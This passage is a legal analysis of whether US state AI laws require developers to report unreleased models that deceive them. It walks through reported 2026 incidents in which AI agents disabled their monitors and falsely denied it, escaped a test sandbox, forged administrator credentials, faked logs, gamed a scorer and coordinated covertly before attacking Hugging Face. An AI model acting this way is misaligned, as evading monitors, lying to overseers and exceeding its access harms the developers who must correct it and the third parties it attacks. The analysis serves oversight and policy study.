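Under this reading, the clause would cover very little, because developers use software to do most of their monitoring. No staff could read everything that thousands of agents do. A model that fools its developer's monitor has deceived the developer, just as a burglar who feeds old footage to a security camera has deceived the building's owner, who relies on the camera. The legislatures also did not limit "monitoring" to monitoring by people.

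The distinction between deceiving humans and deceiving automated systems could matter in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI published a report on rogue agents inside its network. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), the agents had targeted automated systems that evaluate models, and OpenAI found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers". The company did not answer when asked whether that meant there had been some attempts. If only the deception of humans counted, whether OpenAI had anything to report could depend on the answer.

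A system for scoring a model's work is less clearly a control or a form of monitoring. If a model cheats on a programming exercise and gets full marks, it has fooled a grader, but the grader was there to measure skill. If the developer uses the score to decide whether staff may use the model, the grader works as a control. In reinforcement learning, scores determine which behavior the training strengthens, so a developer could describe every grader as a control. A court would probably want something closer to supervision, because otherwise ordinary cheating on exercises would meet this part of the clause.

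### The evaluation exception

A developer doesn't have to report deception that happens in "the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Legislators probably added this exception to avoid discouraging testing. Without it, the companies that looked hardest for deception would have the most to report. A developer that ran 500 tests built to provoke deception might find it in 60 of them, while a developer that ran none would have nothing to report.

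Such tests also tend to be artificial and to put the model under heavy pressure, as Apollo Research's tests of the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot did. They show what a model can be pushed to do, which may be quite different from what it does in ordinary work. The state might struggle to find the serious cases among hundreds of reports about staged ones.

The exception mainly limits what developers must report about shelved models. A developer that shelves a model right after testing it learns almost everything it knows about the model's honesty from evaluations. Suppose a developer runs 40 tests on a model, 15 of them built to provoke deception. The model subverts the developer's monitoring in nine of those 15 and behaves well in the other 25 tests. The developer is alarmed and shelves the model. It doesn't have to report the deception, because all of it occurred in tests built to provoke it.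 If the developer had ignored the results and given the model to its engineers, the same behavior in their daily work could have been reportable.

Tests can also miss deception. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that GPT-6 Astra recognizes when it is being evaluated, which makes it hard to tell whether the model is safe or only behaved well because it knew about the test. That is a reason to give extra weight to deception in ordinary work, as the clause does. But a shelved model does no ordinary work, so if it hid its deception during tests, nobody would have a later chance to detect it.

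#### How far the exception reaches

"This behavior" refers to the deception the clause describes, in which a model subverts its developer's controls or monitoring. A test of whether a model writes misleading advertisements is not designed to elicit such deception, and neither is a test of hacking, chemistry or programming, so the exception doesn't apply if the deception appears unprompted in one of these tests. The legislatures limited the exception by the evaluation's purpose, though they could have excluded everything that happens in "an evaluation".

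A company might try to satisfy the condition by writing in every test plan that the test also looks for deception. That shouldn't work, because "designed" refers to how the testers built the test. A test fits the description if it gives the model a reason to deceive or an apparently unguarded way to do so, but a standard programming test doesn't fit just because its plan has an extra sentence.

It is less clear whether the exception covers simulations of ordinary work. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to see how often it misbehaved, and that purpose supports using the exception. But "elicit" means to draw something out, and replaying ordinary tasks only gives the behavior a chance to occur. California's rule of liberal construction favors a narrow exception, since a wide one would defeat the law's aim of informing the state about emerging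 risks. A developer would have a better chance of withholding these results in New York.

The word "context" could allow a broader reading of the exception. If a model started deceiving its testers in a staged scenario and then deceived the staff who run the company's real systems, the developer could argue that all of the deception arose from the test. A more sensible reading would end the exception when the model leaves the situation the testers built, because they did not design an evaluation of what it does afterward.

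### Increased compared with what?

The last part of the clause is the vaguest. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk, but neither legislature named a baseline.

Suppose a new unreleased model deceives its developer half as often as the previous model did but is much better at hacking. Staff then discover that it has hidden some of its actions from a monitor for a week. Whether the risk has increased depends on what it is compared with.

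| Compared with | Has the risk increased? |
|---|---|
| How often the previous model deceived its developer | No |
| The same model if it had been honest | Yes |
| The risk levels in the developer's framework | Only if the model now belongs in a higher one |
| What the developer believed just before the discovery | Yes, if it had expected the monitor to catch this |

Comparing a model with its predecessor can easily understate the danger of its deception. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. That suggests Astra misbehaves less often, but a rarer deception can be more dangerous if the model is more capable. Comparing the model with an honest version of itself can overstate the danger, because nearly any deception by a capable model would then count as an increase in risk.

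The risk levels in a developer's framework are more concrete. In the lowest of OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control, a model deceives only in narrow situations and with heavy prompting. In the middle tier, it can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. A model placed in the lowest tier would no longer fit that tier's description if it hid its actions during everyday work. But OpenAI still calls most of these tiers exploratory, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the big developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

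The increase in risk is probably best measured against what the developer believed just before the discovery, because an event "demonstrates" increased risk when it gives people a reason to raise their estimate. This reading also fits the purpose of incident reports, which is to tell the state about dangers it doesn't yet know of. But a developer could avoid reporting by always expecting the worst, since no deception would then raise its estimate. A court could address that by asking what a reasonable developer would have believed.

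The increase must also be material. If a developer's estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, the risk is ten times higher but has grown by only 0.0009 percentage points. The definition of catastrophic risk requires a "material" risk, so a large relative increase in a tiny risk is probably not enough. A rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100 would be material in both relative and absolute terms.

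No developer can estimate such chances precisely. In practice, whether a developer must report a deception will depend mostly on what the model could do unmonitored and how well it hid what it was doing. A developer might have to report a lie by a model that can hack into power stations, but not the same lie by a model that can barely write a working program.

### Who decides?

The developer is the first to decide whether it must report an incident. Under its framework, OpenAI investigates a possible safety incident and then analyzes whether the law requires a report. Other companies need some similar process, but the Future of Life Institute found that frameworks sometimes leave it unclear who has the authority to decide.

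The developer doesn't have the final say on whether it must report. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to report, and the court would then decide for itself how the clause applies. An honest mistake would not necessarily protect the company, because the law's defense for reasonable, good-faith statements applies only to the ban on misleading statements, not to missed reports. Good faith could still reduce the penalty.

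The state can sue only if it knows that something happened. According to the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, under SB 53 the state trusts companies to disclose evidence about risk and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. But if a model deceives its developer in private and the company decides it has nothing to report, there is no claim to verify. The company's decision then usually stands unless an employee disagrees and tells the attorney general.

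### Four cases

In each case below, a large developer has trained a model with 3×10^26 operations and never released it. The model harms nobody.

A developer doesn't have to report deception in a test built to provoke it, because the evaluation exception applies. For example, testers might tell a model that the company will replace it on Friday and leave its monitor's settings within reach. If the model changes the settings and denies it, the developer doesn't have to report this, however skillful the deception was and even if the developer shelved the model because of it. That could change if the model went on to interfere with a real monitor after the test ended.

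**Unprompted deception in a hacking test.** Testers ask the model to break into a practice network and forbid it to touch anything else. It reaches a system outside that network and falsifies its activity record so that the testers see only permitted actions. The developer probably has to report this, because the test was designed to measure hacking and nobody prompted the model to deceive its supervisors. The requirement that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk is also fairly easy to meet. A model that can both hack and hide its hacking could carry out a cyberattack without oversight, which is one of the three ways a model can pose a catastrophic risk under the clause.

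The developer would have a good argument that it need not report the deception if the record was part of the test. Hacking tests may include simulated guards for the model to get past, and a model that fools them is doing what its testers asked.

**Deception in ordinary coding work.** An engineer asks the model to make a program run faster. The model turns off a monitor that was slowing the program down and reports that the monitor is still running. The engineer notices the next morning. The evaluation exception can't apply, and the false report kept the monitor off overnight, so only the last part of the clause is in doubt. If the model has no special ability to do harm and this happened once, the developer probably doesn't have to report it. If the model is an expert hacker and the logs show the same behavior in 30 other tasks, the developer probably does, because a model that could cause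 enormous damage would have repeatedly worked without the monitor.

**Deception found during training** On 3 March, researchers find that reinforcement learning has taught the model to disguise forbidden shortcuts so that a monitor doesn't flag them. The model has been doing this for three weeks. They delete the checkpoint on 4 March and resume training from an older one.

If a duty to report arose the day before the developer deleted the checkpoint, the deletion would not cancel it. The exception doesn't apply, because it mentions only evaluations and training is not an evaluation. It might apply if the researchers had built the exercises to provoke deception and train it away, but the wording would still count against that reading.

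If the model was capable of catastrophic harm, the developer probably has to report the deception, by 18 March in California. Its best argument against reporting is that a deleted checkpoint poses no risk, but catastrophic risk can also come from development, and the older checkpoint is about to go through similar training. Three weeks of undetected deception would also suggest that the developer's monitoring is weaker than it had believed. If the deception had appeared and ended before the run passed 10^26 operations, the checkpoint would probably not have been a frontier model, and no report would be due.

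### OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two AI agents doing coding work inside the company had interfered with the systems that monitor for misbehavior. The agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the first episode occurred on 3 October and that OpenAI discovered the second on 6 October. Astra had been public since September, but the clause applies to both released and unreleased models, so the episodes show how it might work for a model that only staff use.

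Some parts of the clause are easy to apply. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that the agents were doing internal coding tasks, so the evaluation exception does not apply. The systems they interfered with were clearly monitoring systems. Both models are almost certainly frontier models, although that depends on how much computing power OpenAI used to train them.

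Deception is clearest in the second episode. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Astra agent falsely answered no when the user asked whether it had removed the monitor. The Sol agent left the interference out of its account to the user, which is a weaker basis for a report.

The agents' purpose is harder to establish. Both had considered whether to keep the monitoring and treated routine instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be a "benign" kind of excessive persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. It planned to test whether the models tend to evade this kind of monitoring in particular. If the clause required proof of a motive, the reporting deadline could pass before a developer had an answer. The false denial looks like concealment when judged by outward behavior,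 and it could have helped keep the monitor off.

The remaining question is whether the episodes showed an increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI did not give either episode its highest severity rating, but that rating guides how urgently the company responds and doesn't settle the legal question. OpenAI also said that the episodes, along with several similar ones, had "exposed a gap" in how it enforces monitoring. A company that discovers such a gap has some reason to raise its estimate of the risk, particularly when it has rated one of the models "Critical" for hacking. But nothing in the public accounts connects either episode to an attack or a weapon, and only one of them involved a direct lie. On these facts, OpenAI probably did not have to report either episode, though the question is close.

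No report to the state is publicly known, and Zorz, Reuters and ABC News do not mention one. The state keeps such reports confidential, so OpenAI may still have filed one. If the second episode was reportable and OpenAI recognized it on 6 October, the 15 days to report it ended on 21 October, one day after the public disclosure. Publishing an account online would not have met the duty to report to Cal OES.

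California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited the October episodes when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes his allegation that the company's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which is close to the wording of the clause. But Boone describes a case about public nuisance and misleading safety promises, and mentions no claim that OpenAI failed to report an incident.

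The public learned of the episodes through OpenAI's voluntary reporting program. In September, the company began publishing regular reports on misbehaving models, starting with six that included cases of models evading oversight, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). That month, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events", referring to other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He wanted legislators to expand the laws so that the public would hear about the next incident at any company.

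## Why did the state say the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold?

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The attack was the first major test of SB 53's duty to report incidents. In August, a Cal OES official told legislators that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The official didn't say which threshold, and the discussion that followed did not cover deception, the only kind of critical safety incident that could plausibly apply.

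### The attack

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

On 8 July, agents got onto the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, reasoning that it might hold answers to the test. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had been helping one another cheat through a message board that OpenAI had never approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

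OpenAI said in its 26 August technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's statement that the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The agents also got into four accounts on four other online services, according to OpenAI's 28 July update (2026).

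Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that OpenAI's models were responsible.

OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The responders shut it down and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents got back onto the internet the next day.

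After the break-in at Hugging Face, agents kept moving through OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its role the next day.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a different account of the discovery, in which OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference could matter legally because both states' reporting deadlines depend on what a developer knew and when.

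### Which models were unreleased?

On 21 July, OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it said that the second model was a research prototype for internal use only and that the company had never intended to release it, although "pre-release" had suggested otherwise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the prototype Internal Model 1.

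| Model | Status during the attack | Part in the attack | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Smaller; its agents copied some private test data into a public dataset | Remained public |
| Internal Model 1 | Unreleased | Drove most of the attack | OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unreleased | None | OpenAI released it in September |

The table includes Astra because accounts of the summer's events often mention it alongside the attack. OpenAI said in July that no model it planned to release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, and in late August it still described Astra as upcoming.

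Internal Model 1 is a clear example of an abandoned model. OpenAI began training it in May or June, tested it in July and then locked it away. The company hasn't disclosed how much computing power the training used, but it describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a frontier model, Internal Model 1 very likely is too.

OpenAI never had to publish a transparency report on Internal Model 1 because it never deployed the model. Internal-use summaries go to the state only every three months by default. An incident report was therefore the only document under SB 53 from which the state could have learned about the attack within days or weeks.

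### What California officials said

The statement about the threshold came on 10 August 2026, at a joint hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee and its select committee on cybersecurity. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state had received any reports through its SB 53 portal. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of homeland security at Cal OES, replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents. He then referred to Bauer-Kahan's earlier mention that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53.

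This didn't directly answer the question about reports, but Snow had said in opening remarks that the public knew of the incidents through voluntary disclosure, not because of any reporting obligation.

Bauer-Kahan responded by listing the requirements as she understood them: a computing threshold, a spending threshold, death or injury to 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. Snow did not correct the list, which mixes two separate parts of the law. The computing and money thresholds help determine which companies the law covers, although the money threshold is based on revenue rather than spending and applies only to large developers. The casualty and damage figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk.

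The list also omitted two ways an incident can qualify without reaching those numbers. Loss of control counts if it injures even one person, and deception can count even if it injures nobody. Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan had described loss of control as reportable only if it could foreseeably cause 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, a much higher threshold than the statute's.

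Asked whether the existing thresholds gave the state enough information, Snow said Cal OES was still evaluating them and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. Bauer-Kahan thought OpenAI's promised public report would probably be more useful than anything the company would have to file under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. OpenAI has since called on the state to strengthen the law.

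These statements show what Cal OES thought, but they have little legal weight. Snow gave a brief oral answer without analyzing the definition, and that answer would not bind the attorney general or a court.

Snow also spoke before the main evidence was public. At the same hearing, John Lindsay of OpenAI said the company was still finishing its investigation and couldn't yet give a "categorical legal or policy classification" of the attack. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports 16 days later.

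### Applying the four kinds of incident

On three of the four grounds for a report, the state's conclusion is easy to defend.

| Kind of critical safety incident | What happened | Did OpenAI have to report on this ground? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with weights, resulting in death or injury | No reported injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Stolen data and a break-in, with losses far below $1 billion | Almost certainly not |
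| Loss of control causing death or injury | A serious loss of control, but no reported injury | No |
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Forged credentials and attempts to tamper with logs, mostly around a hacking test | Open to dispute |

The statute requires death or bodily injury, and a data breach is neither. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in any ordinary sense of the phrase. They left an environment meant to contain them, attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test, and went on for days without OpenAI stopping them.

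The attack does not qualify for reporting on the ground of catastrophic risk because it caused less than $1 billion in damage. It fits other parts of that definition well, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the complaint. A court could reach a different result only by accepting that harm below $1 billion is enough. That reading is already strained, and it would be much harder to defend for the attack on Hugging Face.

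### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The state's conclusion is most open to challenge on the deception clause. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the attack met every part of the clause. They noted that public reporting did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August reports supplied some of that evidence.

According to Greenblatt, the agents found a way to cheat on all of ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their answers, including by trying to tamper with logs. Mission Local, citing the same investigation, reports that agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

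Faking a log is clearly deceptive, but it is less clear that the agents did it to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. Their target seems to have been a scorer, which measures performance. They believed the scorer would check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version didn't. If a court looked at results, the agents subverted nothing, because the check they tried to fool did not exist. A court that looked at purpose would still have to decide whether such a check would have been a control.

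OpenAI's timeline contains stronger evidence. On 13 July, agents forged administrator credentials for an internal OpenAI service. The service used credentials to control who could do what, so the forgery targeted a control. A forged credential works because the system identifies the holder as somebody else, and OpenAI relies on that system to tell people apart. That makes the forgery closer to deception than to ordinary hacking, although OpenAI could argue otherwise.

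The message board is weaker evidence of deception. Agents used it without permission and continued after OpenAI had cleared it, but communicating through an unexpected channel isn't necessarily deceptive. OpenAI staff had also seen agents using it in May.

#### Was the deception part of the evaluation?

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local also describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

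Both descriptions make the evaluation exception sound broader than it is. The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer's own controls, and ExploitGym measures hacking. Arnold and Llerena also thought the exception arguably didn't apply, because as far as they knew nobody had designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.

OpenAI's best reply is that the test, run with safeguards turned down, required models to get past security controls, and they did. Some deception is normal in hacking. But the test provided practice targets, and nobody designed it to find out whether the models would forge credentials for OpenAI's real systems.

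The exception is even less helpful for the earlier events, because the first messages on the board appeared during training runs in May, and training is not an evaluation. However, those episodes are harder to rely on because they contain less deception.

#### Did it show an increase in catastrophic risk?

Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest part of the clause to satisfy. They argued that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries is far less severe than mass casualties.

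There is also considerable evidence against the state's position. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) in July that, on a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, the models were at the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest level. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this. In its own announcement, the company wrote that the attack implied that "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings", and it later called the incident a "warning shot". If a company learns this about its models, and that its isolated test environment failed to contain them, it has good reason to raise its estimate of the risk.

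But the statute requires the manner of the deception to demonstrate the increased risk. OpenAI could argue that the hacking demonstrated the risk and the deception added little. Its staff saw the message board in May and traced the June alert to the right evaluation. They let the tests continue because they misjudged what they saw, not because the agents tricked them.

That is probably OpenAI's strongest argument, but it applies better to May and June than to July. The agents forged the administrator credentials on 13 July, then moved through OpenAI's network for six days before the company noticed. If the credentials helped them avoid detection or reach more systems, the deception itself made the agents more dangerous.

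The independent investigation can't settle this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited the investigators to events up to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded, according to Mission Local. Most of the agents' activity against OpenAI itself came after that date, and that activity matters most under a clause about deceiving the developer.

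Based on the facts published in August, a court could reasonably decide that OpenAI had to report the attack. The case for requiring a report is stronger than it was for the October episodes, in which agents interfered with monitoring but attacked nobody outside the company. Cal OES may still have been right, but to show that, it would have to explain why the forged credentials and faked logs don't count, and it hasn't done so publicly.

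### Other incidents in 2026

Mission Local reports that SB 53 also failed to cover several other incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases of its models breaking into real organizations' systems. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that these were not escapes. An outside company running the tests had mistakenly left internet access open, although the models were told they had none. The three organizations had names very similar to those in the test examples, and the models got in using basic techniques.

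One of the three cases involved a model below the frontier threshold, according to Guru. California could not have required a report on that case even if somebody had died. Guru's account of the other two describes neither an injury nor an attempt to deceive Anthropic, so Anthropic probably did not have to report them.

At the same hearing, Snow named Meta as a third company whose AI systems had gained unauthorized access to the production systems of real businesses. Snow said that in all these cases the companies were training or testing the AI systems internally and no human had directed the intrusions.

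KQED reports that the day before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Mission Local, Reuters in September linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI would have to report that attack to California only if it, too, caused an injury or enormous damage, or involved the kind of deception the law covers.

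SB 53 doesn't require a report just because such incidents keep happening. If a developer's agent broke into a different small business every week, the developer would not have to file an incident report unless one of those break-ins qualified on its own.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on the 30th, and sued on 16 November 2026. The complaint, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It has two legal bases, both much older than SB 53:

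- The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its users and the public by promising safeguards and monitoring that it did not deliver.
- Public-nuisance law deals with interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

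Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents during testing more than 80 times, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. These figures don't show how serious the incidents were. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report any of them if nobody was hurt and none involved the kind of deception the law covers.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The complaint alleges that the company responded to subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

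OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the attack the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behavior. He cited its technical reports, the independent review and its stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office.

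#### Is SB 53 part of the case?

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. The introduction doesn't mention SB 53 either, and neither Boone nor Xinhua reports a claim under it.

Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, and California courts let plaintiffs prove these by showing violations of other statutes. Some of his allegations already overlap with duties under SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework. He also alleges that OpenAI made misleading safety promises, and SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk. Neither duty depends on whether the attack was a critical safety incident.

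The older laws have practical advantages for the state. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations, but SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for financial penalties. To prove a nuisance or an unfair practice, he also doesn't have to show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, or argue about whether a forged credential deceives anyone.

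The Unfair Competition Law carries a smaller penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every affected user separately.

Attorney General Bonta's choice suggests that SB 53 was not the easiest law to use for this attack. It doesn't show that he agrees with Cal OES about the threshold, or that SB 53 doesn't cover unreleased models. Lawyers often choose the claims that are easiest to prove and offer the most useful remedies. Bonta may also have lacked the evidence for an SB 53 claim, given the complaint about what OpenAI had handed over.

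Other states also looked to existing laws, since most have no equivalent of SB 53. In August, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026).

### The same attack in New York

New York's RAISE Act was not in force in July 2026. If the same attack happened in 2027, the answer would be mostly the same as in California, because the two laws define a critical safety incident identically. The developer would not have to report the attack on the grounds of injury or damage, and whether the deception clause applied would be just as debatable. New York would have a slightly harder time with the close questions, since its law has no instruction to interpret it liberally.

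The RAISE Act would cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers in New York, but it would cover Internal Model 1 only if OpenAI developed or ran that model at least partly in the state. If OpenAI did all of that work elsewhere, New York could ask for a report on the public model's smaller role in the attack but not on the unreleased model that led it.

The two laws differ mainly in their reporting deadlines. The table shows when a report would have been due under each law if what OpenAI knew on a given date had been enough to start the reporting period.

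| What OpenAI knew | California's 15 days | New York's 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: staff trace an alert to ExploitGym | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July: responders find that agents had administrator control of an internal service | 20 July | 8 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

The last row is the most realistic starting point, because by then OpenAI knew about a real attack on another company. Its public announcement on 21 July came within New York's 72-hour deadline, but a blog post would not have replaced a report to the state.

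The earlier dates are less likely but possible. On 26 June, agents had used a forged credential to gain administrator control of the internal service. If responders understood this on 5 July, New York could argue that they had enough facts to reasonably believe a reportable deception had occurred. The report would then have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Under California's deadline, OpenAI could have waited until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

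An early report might have led officials to ask questions or warn other companies, but it would not have stopped the tests. Neither law lets the state halt a developer's experiments while it looks into an incident.

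## Who learns about a model that stays inside the company?

A state can also learn about an unreleased model when nothing has gone wrong. Every three months by default, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. From January 2027, it must also send one to New York's DIGIT. Both these summaries and incident reports are confidential, so the public may never learn about the models they describe.

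### What goes into an internal-use summary

SB 53 requires developers to summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use, so they must include assessments that found little danger. But if nobody has assessed a model, the law requires no summary for it.

The table applies this rule to a model that a large developer trains with 3×10^26 operations and never releases.

| What the company did | Must it send a summary? |
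|---|---|
| Assessed the risk of letting staff use the model, then shelved it | Yes |
| Let staff use the model for six months without assessing it | No |
| Assessed only the risk of selling the model, then shelved it | Probably not |
| Assessed the risk that a thief could steal the stored weights | Probably not, because the law lists storage and use separately |

A company that lets staff use a model for six months without assessing it may be violating its own framework, which must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use. The state would have trouble noticing, because neither law expressly requires a developer to report that it made no assessments. A company that skipped one could look the same to Cal OES as a company with nothing to assess. The Reason Foundation reads the duty to file summaries more strictly, as requiring one every quarter even when nothing has changed. Under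 that reading, a missing summary would be easier to notice.

Neither legislature settled whether testing counts as internal use. If it does, companies would have to include more assessments, such as any assessment of whether a model could escape during its two weeks of tests.

Neither law specifies what a summary must contain. A company might write that it assessed four internal models during the quarter and found no material catastrophic risk from any of them. That could be enough, even without model names, test results or amounts of computing power. An official reading it couldn't tell whether the company had since abandoned one of the four. DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to ask for more detail, but Cal OES has no general rulemaking power.

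The summary may also arrive long after the decision. If a company assesses a model on 5 January and abandons it on 20 January, the state might not hear about either step until the end of March. In California, the company can lengthen the delay by choosing a different schedule. If it chose to report once a year, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that this was not "reasonable". In New York, DIGIT could refuse such a schedule under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

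### What is known about the filings

A developer that followed the default schedule from January 2026 would have sent California about three summaries by early December. The total number of summaries the state has received is not publicly known. Cal OES gives no count on the web page that links to its portal, and its representative didn't answer directly when a legislator asked in August whether any reports had come in. It is also not publicly known whether any summary covered Internal Model 1, the unreleased OpenAI model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

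New York's duty hasn't started yet. DIGIT launched its portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The portal requires a login, and the state's announcement doesn't name the companies that have registered.

The Reason Foundation worries that companies could file summaries that satisfy the law but give officials very little information. Whether that happens depends partly on what Cal OES does with the summaries. The statute requires the office to review developers' incident reports but not their internal-use summaries, so it could legally file away a worrying summary without reviewing it.

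### What people can't obtain by asking

California exempted incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from its Public Records Act, which journalists and researchers often use to get government documents. Cal OES must also limit access to the internal-use summaries to personnel with "a specific need to know", so most state officials won't see them either.

The California Legislature explained in the act that it was concerned publishing these documents could endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with.

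New York has a similar exemption, but it appears to cite the wrong section by mistake. It covers reports of internal-use assessments made under section 1421 of the law, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. California's exemption cites the right section. New York's drafters probably put the duty in a different place from California's and didn't update the reference.

A journalist could therefore ask DIGIT for the summaries on the ground that New York's exemption doesn't cover them, but that argument would probably fail. If a court read the exemption's reference to Section 1421 literally, the exemption would protect almost nothing, because that section deals with frameworks and transparency reports, which companies have to publish anyway. The New York State Senate's text also requires DIGIT to let developers submit the summaries "confidentially" and to protect them from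 unauthorized access.

Under California's law, companies may also redact from their public documents whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

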